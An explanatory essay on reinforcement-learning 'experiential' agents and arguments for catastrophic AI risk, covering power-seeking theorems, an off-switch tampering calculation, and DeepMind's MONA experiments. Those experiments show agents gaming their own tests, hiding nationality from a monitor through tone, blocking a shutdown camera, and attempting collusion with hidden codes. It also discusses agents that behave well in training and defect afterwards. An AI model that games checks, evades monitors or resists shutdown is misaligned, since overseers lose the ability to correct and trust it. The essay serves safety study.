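# Learning from experience and the case for catastrophic AI risk

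## What is the experiential paradigm, and why does it raise a question about danger?

The experiential paradigm is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system gets its abilities mainly by acting in an environment, observing what happens, and adjusting its behaviour to do better. It rests on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Its best-known advocates are Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, and David Silver, who led the RL team at Google DeepMind and helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. Both think that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, learn too much from people and too little from the world, and both left their employers in 2026 to build alternatives.

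Their programme bears on an older debate about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Many of the classic arguments for this risk predate language models and concern agents that pursue a goal in the world over a long time. The systems Silver and Sutton want to build fit that description fairly well. To see why, it helps to know how RL works and how it differs from how developers make language models.

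### The reinforcement learning loop

RL divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. A chess program observes the board, moves a piece, and gets a reward if it eventually wins. The reward function is the rule that turns events into this number, and RL theory puts almost no limit on what that rule may be. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton said in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it might have to do with getting nuts.

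The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total of future rewards, so somebody has to decide how much the distant future counts. The usual device is a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward a little for every step of delay. The agent then tries to maximise

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a delay of a hundred steps cuts a reward to about 0.00003 of its face value, and the agent has practically no reason to work for it. With γ at 0.999, the same reward keeps about 90% of its value. RL researchers call the stretch of future that carries real weight the horizon. A rule of thumb puts it at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten in the first case and a thousand in the second.

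A long horizon brings a practical difficulty, because the reward may arrive so late that the agent can't tell which of its actions earned it. The standard remedy is a value function, the agent's learned estimate V of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Temporal difference learning, a method Sutton invented, compares the estimate before an action with the estimate after it:

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

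If δ is positive, things have gone better than the agent expected, and the learning rule strengthens the action that led there. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a knight, and raises the estimate to 0.7. The game isn't over and the reward is still zero, but with γ close to 1 the capture produces a δ of roughly 0.2, and the program learns from it at once. Patel asked how an agent could ever learn to run a start-up, when the reward might come only once in ten years. Sutton answered that the same process works on a larger scale, because progress raises the founder's estimate of eventual success, and that rise rewards the steps along the way.

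Sutton's full agent has two further parts. Perception builds a representation of where the agent is now. A transition model, or world model, is a set of beliefs about what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The agent learns this model from everything it senses. Reward is only a small part of the model, though Sutton considers it crucial.

### How developers make a language model

A language model first learns from human text rather than from experience. In this stage, called pretraining, which is also the longest-established, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network can then continue almost any text as a person might have. This is imitative learning, because the network is trained to match what people actually wrote.

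Developers apply RL afterwards. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The developer then uses RL to push the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the human judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, the program checks the answer or runs tests on the code, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass.

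RLHF is RL only in a fairly limited sense. Human raters replace the value function, and the model has little need to explore because it has already learned from human text. RLVR is closer to the original idea of RL, and its early successes are partly why Silver and Sutton thought the field was about to shift toward learning from experience.

### The four features

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 preprint of a book chapter by Silver and Sutton, makes the case for the experiential paradigm. It starts from the claim that human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model, or soon will have. Existing text also doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the agent does, and the agent's own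 experience is the obvious candidate.

Silver and Sutton describe experiential agents by four features, the first of which is the stream. A language model of early 2025 typically worked in short episodes, in which a user asked, the model answered, and little or nothing carried over to the next conversation. An experiential agent would act, observe and learn in one continuous stream lasting months or years. In one of their examples, a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices follows sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjusts its advice as trends appear. A language tutor would likewise follow a student for years. A science agent might try to find a new material or reduce carbon dioxide, running simulations and proposing experiments over a long period.

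What the agent does with the stream matters more than the stream's length. In each example, the agent chooses its steps to maximise long-term success, and Silver and Sutton say explicitly that a single step may bring no immediate benefit or even do harm in the short term. They want the agent to have a long horizon as well as a long memory, in the terms used above. They contrast such agents with systems that answer a request but cannot measure, let alone optimise, the answer's later effects.

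Second, these agents would act and observe in the world directly, not only through text. They would take some actions that people also use, such as clicking through a computer interface, and others better suited to machines, such as running code, calling other software, pointing a telescope, or moving a robotic arm in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton noted that prototype agents had already begun to do this by operating a computer through its ordinary screen and keyboard. They expect agents with this freedom to find strategies "that might never occur to a human".

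Their argument depends most on the third feature, grounded reward. Under RLHF, a person judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They think this limits performance, because an agent can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A grounded reward comes from measuring the consequences. For the health agent, it might combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. The tutor could use exam results, and the science agent could use measurements of carbon dioxide or the tensile strength of a simulated material. People can still supply the reward if they report on effects, for example by saying whether a cake was good after eating it rather than guessing from the recipe.

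A capable agent might need only one such signal. Silver and Sutton cite a hypothesis that they and two colleagues published in *Reward is Enough* (2021). It holds that even a simple goal in a complex environment may require so many skills that an agent that pursues it well enough becomes broadly intelligent. Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed signal would make a poor general assistant, and they sketch a reward function that changes with users' goals and feedback.

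The last feature is how agents reason. Language models that reason before answering mostly do so by writing out a chain of thought in human language. Silver and Sutton consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation, and they expect agents to discover better ones, perhaps made of symbols or continuous numbers that no person would recognise as reasoning. They also worry that agents will inherit errors from human thought. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more reasoning from the same texts would not have corrected the mistake. People corrected it by experiment. So Silver and Sutton want an agent to plan using a model of the world that it keeps testing. Before the health agent recommends a gym, it would predict how the recommendation will affect the user's heart rate and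 sleep, then compare the prediction with what happened.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is a position paper and reports no new experiments. The achievements it relies on come from domains where a computer can score every attempt perfectly. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go and chess by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, proved theorems at medal standard for the International Mathematical Olympiad after generating about a hundred million proofs by interacting with a formal proof checker. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing agents never moved beyond simulators with a single precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world, and that this is why the field turned to human data. They believe this move is now possible, which should be treated as a forecast by two people with an excellent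 record in the area.

### Sutton's case against language models

The paper leaves room for language models, which an agent might use to choose actions or to simulate their consequences. Sutton gave them much less credit in a conversation with Patel five months later. Patel summarized Sutton's view with the phrase "dead end". Sutton didn't use that phrase in his answers, but the summary is fair, since he said that a system without a goal is "starting in the wrong place".

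He means this literally. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he denies that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. Patel replied that a model which wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, closer to computation than to learning about an empirical world, and that there the systems are "in some way given that goal". This looks like a substantial concession. If a checkable reward is enough to supply a goal in mathematics, then his claim that the models lack goals still holds for pretraining but gets weaker as developers add RLVR for more kinds of task.

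Sutton's second complaint is that language models lack ground truth. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a first guess that experience can then improve. Sutton answered that a guess has to be a guess about something. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check what people have told it. He argued that a language model in conversation has no such standard and will not change because of what the user says next. Patel objected that next-token prediction does involve predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model itself should say, not what the world will do in response. This distinction is sound for a model in use, but shakier for pretraining, where the text includes both sides of many exchanges and the model has to predict the replies as well.

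The complaint that has held up best is that language models don't learn on the job. Sutton bases it on what he calls the big world hypothesis: the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it will have to learn the habits of a particular client or company as it works. A language model can hold such facts in its context window, the text in front of it during a task, but using the model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Sutton's kind of agent would store the new knowledge directly in its weights. Patel agrees that this is needed and makes it the central point of his restatement of Sutton's position. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself counts adaptation within the context as a form of learning from experience.

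Sutton and Patel's main disagreement is over whether an experiential agent could be built on a language model. Sutton says no, for a historical reason. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he observed that AI methods relying on human knowledge kept losing to general methods that exploit more computation, and he expects the same to happen to language models. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake but has always turned out to be one in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it, though he said he was speculating about the cause. Later in the conversation he described the lesson as an empirical observation about the past seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by using no human games. AlphaProof fits his argument less well, because it began with around a hundred thousand proofs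 by human mathematicians and only then learned from its own experience, which is roughly the approach Patel was defending.

By Sutton's own account, the general experiential agent was still a research problem in late 2025, and RL lacked some of the pieces needed to build it. Such an agent must apply what it learns in one situation to others, and he said that no current method does this well. Where systems do generalise, he said, it's because researchers tinkered until they found a representation that worked.

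### Who is building such agents

It is now a well-funded research problem. Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe. The state-owned British Business Bank confirms the size of the round and its own $20 million share, and lists Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google among the other investors. The round valued the company at $5.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Britain's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, but the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* does not disclose the amount.

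Silver's stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in every meaningful way. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe a system that learns everything from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining. This is a purer version of the idea than the 2025 paper required. In June Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, chose Google Cloud to provide its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, according to Kahn (2026)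 in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Four were former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II.

Sutton's venture, Oak Lab, looks very different. He founded it with his former student Khurram Javed after they left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes it as a boutique firm. They hope to build an agent that learns continually, in real time, on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says he wants fundamentally new ideas, whereas he and Silver had written in their paper that today's technology,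 with the right algorithms, was a sufficient foundation. The founders of the two companies agree about where AI should go but seem to disagree about how much still has to be invented.

### The risks that Silver and Sutton concede

In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton state that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks". Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene by default, and so require a high degree of trust. Agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also mention job losses, as agents take on long-term problem-solving and innovation that people had considered uniquely human.

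Silver and Sutton set three possible benefits against these risks. First, an experiential agent can adapt when its surroundings change, and it might notice that its behaviour is worrying or distressing people and change it. Second, its reward function can also change, so people could gradually correct a bad one. Third, experiments in the physical world take time, as drug trials do, which may slow AI's self-improvement.

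In describing the second benefit, Silver and Sutton cite the best-known thought experiment in the field, from a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a machine that sets out to make paperclips consumes the Earth's resources. An agent with almost any other goal that reaches far enough into the future also has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve the goal. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. It applies only to an agent that has a goal, looks far ahead and can act on the world, and the danger grows if people can't follow the agent's plans or revise its aims in time.

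A language model as Sutton describes it hardly meets these conditions, because it has no goal, does not choose its outputs for their consequences, and stops learning when it is released. Someone who accepted his description could reasonably conclude that the classic arguments do not apply to language models. But the system that Silver and Sutton propose instead would choose its actions for their long-term results, take its reward from the world rather than from a person's approval, keep changing while in use, and perhaps think in a form that nobody can read. Silver and Sutton present these properties as the source of superhuman ability, and they are nearly the same ones that the arguments for catastrophe assume.

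## Does a longer horizon give an agent more reason to seek power and resist shutdown?

Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. For instance, a system has reason to improve itself because a better system will achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is. Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012, claiming that it holds for a wide range of final goals and situations. The usual list of convergent means includes gathering resources, avoiding shutdown, improving oneself and keeping one's current goals.

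The argument does not require a machine to have a will to live. A chess program guards its queen because losing it usually makes winning harder, and the argument holds that an agent would protect its electricity, money and freedom from interference for the same reason. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this claim but did not prove it, and sceptics suspected them of reading human ambition into machines. Stating the claim mathematically makes it easier to see whether the horizon matters.

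### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues supplied the mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A Markov decision process normally includes a reward function too, but Turner and colleagues leave it open and ask which actions would be best under most possible reward functions.

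They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take V*, the value of the best policy starting from s, and average it over many possible reward functions R. They also subtract the reward of s itself, which the agent can't control, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as the horizon grows:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

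Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent has to stay forever, has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one random reward. A state that lets the agent choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two random rewards.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and the options behind the right door include a copy of everything behind the left one. If a reward function makes the left door the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the right door better. Every reward function that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right one, so across all the ways of shuffling the rewards, at least as many favour the right door as the left.

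This result holds for any horizon, but few realistic environments contain such an exact copy. The main theorem requires less symmetry, but it assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. Such an agent ignores rewards that it collects only on the way and considers only where it can end up. For most reward functions, the best place lies in the larger set of possible endings. Shutdown is a single ending from which the agent can reach nothing else, so in an environment with many other endings, most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, replacing its usual score with arbitrary reward functions. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other configurations, so most of these reward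 functions favour dodging the ghost.

A small example that can be solved by hand shows how the horizon affects an agent's choice. The agent starts at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches an end state, where it stays and collects that state's reward at every step. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can move to any one of three other end states and stay there. The rewards for the junction and the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution.

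An agent with γ at 0 looks only at the next reward. It compares the left end state with the junction, and since these are two draws from the same distribution, it goes right half the time. An agent with γ very close to 1 hardly cares about the junction's own reward, which it collects only once. It compares the left end state with the best of the three on the right. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best one, so this agent goes right three quarters of the time. If the rewards lie evenly between 0 and 1, there is also a simple formula for every agent in between:

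probability of going right = 1/2 + γ/4

The formula gives 72.5% for γ = 0.9, almost as much as for an infinitely patient agent. A horizon of ten steps is enough here because the three end states are only two steps away. If they were at the end of a corridor of a hundred steps, γ in the formula would become γ¹⁰⁰. The agent with γ = 0.9 would then go right almost exactly half the time, as if the extra options didn't exist, while an agent with γ = 0.999 would still go right about 73% of the time. So a horizon is long or short only relative to the time power takes to bring rewards. Outside toy examples, that time is often long. It takes months or years to build up money or trust, so an agent that looks only ten minutes ahead has no reason to start.

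The number of options also matters. With 99 end states on the right, the patient agent would go right under 99% of possible reward functions. These percentages don't measure how often an agent with one particular reward function will go right.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to their results. The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a perfectly optimal policy. Real tasks usually hide part of the state, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Counting all reward functions equally also ignores the fact that designers try to choose good ones. The paper doesn't establish when an agent's power comes at people's expense. Turner had already retreated from a stronger claim in a post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he conceded that one of his early results linking power-seeking to instrumental convergence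 was "a bit tautological". He still thought there was a good chance that a fully general theorem existed.

### When removing the risk of shutdown pays

The theorem counts reward functions, but it doesn't show how much an agent could gain by avoiding shutdown. A second example does, with illustrative numbers. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step it works, and at every step there is a 1% chance that its operators shut it down permanently. It can also stop work for 20 steps, earning no reward and without interruption, to remove the risk entirely. Should it stop work to do this?

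If the agent keeps working for T steps, its expected reward is (1 − 0.99ᵀ)/0.01. If it removes the risk first, it gets T − 20.

| Steps that count (T) | Carry on working | Remove the risk first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5 | 30 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 980 |

The two options break even at about 71 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon does worse by tampering with the off switch, even if it knows how to do it. At 1,000 steps, tampering yields nearly ten times as much as honest work. The result depends only slightly on the assumption that nobody interrupts the agent during the 20 steps. If the usual 1% risk applies during that time, the break-even point moves to about 95 steps. Replacing the fixed cut-off with a discount factor gives the same pattern, and tampering becomes the better option at a γ of about 0.98.

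A more realistic agent might get caught. Suppose operators who notice the attempt shut the agent down before it has earned anything. At 100 steps, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 21%, but at 1,000 steps it is worthwhile even if that chance is nearly 90%. The threat of shutdown, the overseers' main deterrent, is much less effective against an agent that would lose almost everything to an eventual shutdown anyway.

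The example doesn't specify what the reward is for, and it could be for curing patients. The result depends on the agent receiving a positive reward at every step and on shutdown ending those rewards. An agent that lost 1 at every step would have reason to welcome shutdown, and an agent whose task ends after 50 steps should leave the switch alone. Silver and Sutton's health agent, with its horizon of months or years, is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

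### What happens when developers shorten the horizon

If a long horizon creates the incentive, developers could try training agents with a short one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *MONA* (2025). They studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action gains nothing by itself but sets up a later reward. Removing an off switch has the same structure.

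MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary RL, training favours the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected future reward:

r + γV(next situation)

MONA removes the second term, which amounts to setting γ to 0, and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

r + A

Here A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made before seeing what the action leads to. The overseer can be a person or another system. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps in a long plan, but only if the plan makes sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the approval itself. The MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer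 about the current action, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick for later.

They compared the two methods in three artificial settings, and gave both methods the same feedback in the two settings that used language models. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL had learned to exploit this gap. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, better set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

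The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from that text alone whether to accept it. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model trained with ordinary RL scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mentions of nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing an English applicant's finances in gloomier terms than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its score collapsed. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference to it.

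The third setting, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to showing an agent resisting shutdown. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then deliver both. This takes a few extra steps, but it disables the mechanism that would have stopped the agent and lets it earn more reward afterwards.

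Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures from the data the DeepMind team released. The agent trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also lengthened the horizon gradually, and the agent went from behaving well to hacking. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took several boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons, just as a longer corridor delays the effect in the fork example. They also started MONA from an agent that always hacked, and the agent stopped hacking. This suggests that the shorter horizon removes the incentive to hack, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering how.

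These experiments are small, and in the two settings with language models, the longest possible horizon is two steps. The researchers also told the programming model to be a bad programmer so that RL would have something to improve. In a failed experiment, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to discover that both would profit from taking turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion, including hints in their messages and codes hidden in their bids, but none became stable, and the agents ended up competing just as they did under MONA. A long horizon gives an agent a reason to find a profitable strategy, but the agent may still fail to learn it.

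This kind of safety makes an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary RL almost by definition, and they give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at the time thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so MONA would probably never have learned it. The method isn't limited to imitating people, since an agent that picks whichever action an expert rates highest can outperform the expert. But it won't learn a long-term plan that nobody understands, whether the plan is brilliant or terrible. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

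Good approval may also be hard to obtain. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with models that had to learn what to approve. The best agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. His training runs were short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects too little training. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learned overseer could keep an agent both safe and useful.

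A bigger difficulty for the experiential paradigm is that MONA depends on the prejudgement Silver and Sutton want to abolish, because the overseer has to base approval on what they expect to happen. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on simulated outcomes, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each loan application, the hidden signals about nationality came back. A developer apparently cannot both ground the reward in later consequences and use MONA to keep the agent short-sighted.

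### Why AlphaZero stays on the board

AlphaZero looks like a counterexample to the claim that strong RL agents seek power. Its horizon covers the whole game, since its only reward is the final result, and it will sacrifice a piece for an advantage many moves later. Yet it has never tried to acquire more computers or stop anyone from switching it off.

AlphaZero does seek power within a game of chess. It protects its king, keeps its pieces mobile and restricts its opponent's choices, all of which help with almost any goal one could have on a chessboard. But its states are board positions, its actions are legal moves, and it looks ahead using the rules of chess, so its search cannot represent gaining more computers or being shut down by an engineer mid-game. Its horizon also ends with the game. Every game starts from the same opening position, so nothing it does in one game can improve its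 prospects in the next.

AlphaZero therefore shows that great skill and a long horizon within a task don't by themselves make an agent seek power outside it. The agent would also need three other things together. It would need a model of the world that includes its overseers and their likely behavior. It would need actions that affect them, such as sending messages, spending money or running code on a connected computer. And its horizon would have to extend beyond the current task to the time when an overseer might step in. A chess program that understood its engineers could still only move pieces. A robot vacuum cleaner might knock out its own plug or block a door, but without a model of people it would do so by accident. And the off-switch example shows that an agent with the knowledge and the means still has no reason to act if it looks only 50 steps ahead.

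A real-world stream of experience is likely to supply all of these conditions. If the agent works among people, its world model will come to include the people who correct it. The computers and equipment it operates give it ways to reach them, and no reset cuts its horizon short. A health agent, for example, loses all future reward if its user deletes it. Its power-seeking strategy might be modest, perhaps offering a little more reassurance whenever the user seems to be losing interest. That strategy requires only a world model accurate enough to predict which messages keep people from leaving.

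However, an agent that learns from one unbroken stream of experience can't learn from its own permanent shutdown the way AlphaZero learns from a lost game, because no later update takes place. Trial and error alone therefore won't teach the agent to avoid the off switch. It would have to work out the danger from its world model, or from milder setbacks such as losing access to an account. This limit offers some protection against simple agents, but much less against the kind that Silver and Sutton hope for, which predicts the consequences of its actions before taking them.

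An accurate model of the overseer also makes the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that an agent with harmful long-term goals would behave well as long as it predicted that supervisors would penalise misbehaviour. It would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour, and it would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. This argument assumes that the agent has such goals, but if it does, its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will do when the penalties stop.

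### How far trained agents resemble the agents in the theorem

Philosophers have questioned how much follows from instrumental convergence even for ideally rational agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines an agent whose desires are random and asks which choices rationality alone would favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later, as in the fork. He finds no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. The size of the bias towards more options depends heavily on the environment. When one choice leads to three options and the other to one, 75% of reward functions favour the first choice and the rest favour the second.

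David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made a related objection twice. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he raised five challenges to results like Turner's. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful for many goals, but it is a much stronger claim that AI agents will seek so much of it that humanity loses control. The off-switch example supports his objection. The agent gains by removing a 1% risk, but the calculation gives it no reason to seize resources afterwards or harm anyone along the way. An argument for catastrophe must also assume that people would try to stop the agent, that it could overpower them, and that it would gain enough to justify the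 conflict.

Christian Tarsney defends a qualified version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He thinks power is a convergent goal but warns that this often predicts little, because in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent with more money is more powerful than one with more allies. He argues that prediction gets easier when an agent has the chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the thesis will be a poor guide to how a language tutor behaves but a better guide to how the superintelligence that Silver hopes to build would behave.

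Goal preservation, one item on the list, is also disputed. Gallow finds a bias towards it, but Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, a rational agent might let people change its goals. But their argument doesn't remove an agent's reason to avoid shutdown while it still has those goals.

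For RL, the most serious objection comes from Turner himself. His theorem describes optimal agents and gives all reward functions equal weight. But a trained agent may not pursue its training reward, as he argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The goals it does acquire are also not random, because training shapes them to suit its designers. A theorem about most possible goals might therefore not apply to the few that training produces.

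Turner and Tadepalli (2022) answer part of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. They show that a decision-making process tends to seek power if it is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many ways of making decisions have this property, including some that involve learning. RL training appeals to developers partly because they can change its target by changing the reward.

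Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply to the point about random goals. They observe that training tests an agent's goal only in the situations that occur during training, so many different goals would produce the same behaviour there. They call these goals the training-compatible set. Suppose the agent then faces a new situation where it can either accept shutdown or go on to states it has never visited. A goal in the set may lead it to accept shutdown by giving the shutdown state a high reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of a state the agent could reach and keep returning to creates a new goal that leads it to avoid shutdown. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training. If n states allow such a swap, each goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown has n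 counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead to avoiding shutdown. With three such states that is 75%, the same figure as at the fork.

A longer horizon raises n. The swap works only if the discounted number of visits to the other state exceeds one, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. A state that the agent can reach in ten steps and then stay in qualifies once γ passes about 0.82, while one that takes a hundred steps needs a γ of about 0.97. As the agent becomes more patient, more distant states qualify, and avoiding shutdown is better for a larger share of goals.

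Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to test them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards can't be negative, and that the new situation is so different that the agent can't reach any familiar state from it. An agent that keeps learning while it works doesn't fit the last assumption well, because its training never stops, but a long life in an open world will also bring it into more unfamiliar situations than a game could. Their most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from those compatible with it. A neural network applies what it has learned from familiar states to similar new ones, so the rewards it attaches to new states can't vary as freely as the swap requires. If an agent has often accepted interruptions and done well, it might have learned a goal that favours accepting a shutdown too. Or it might have learned to put up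 with interruptions only because they were brief. Both goals are compatible with the same training record, and we can't tell which one the agent has by counting possible goals.

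## Would an agent that never stops learning acquire goals nobody intended?

How an agent chooses its plans gives us clues about which goal it has learned, which we can't determine by counting the goals that fit its training record. To choose a plan, an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton propose predicts outcomes with a world model and scores them with its value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The reward function plays no part in that choice. It produces a number only after the agent has acted, so the agent can carry out a plan that its reward function would score badly.

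### How a planner comes to prefer the wrong plan

Suppose Silver and Sutton's health agent is trying to improve a user's sleep. It might suggest an evening walk, a gym or an earlier bedtime. For each plan, the world model predicts the situations that will follow, and the value function scores them. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score. The user's wearable device then measures that night's sleep, and the reward function turns the measurement into a reward. Temporal difference learning uses the reward to adjust the score, so if a walk helps less than the agent predicted, walks will score lower next time.

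This loop keeps the value function's predictions close to the actual rewards for plans the agent has tried often. The score of a new plan hasn't been corrected in this way. It depends on how much the predicted situations resemble ones the agent already knows, and the resemblance may be superficial.

Searching for the best plan makes the problem worse. Suppose the best familiar plan earns 10 and the agent knows this. It also considers some new plans that would all earn 0, but its estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. With ten new plans, the chance that at least one is estimated above 10 is about 6%. With a thousand, it is 99.8%, so the agent will almost certainly choose a worthless plan. This happens even though the agent has no bias towards bad plans, because it picks the highest estimate and the highest estimates on a long list are mostly errors. A more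 inventive agent is more likely to make this mistake because it considers more new plans.

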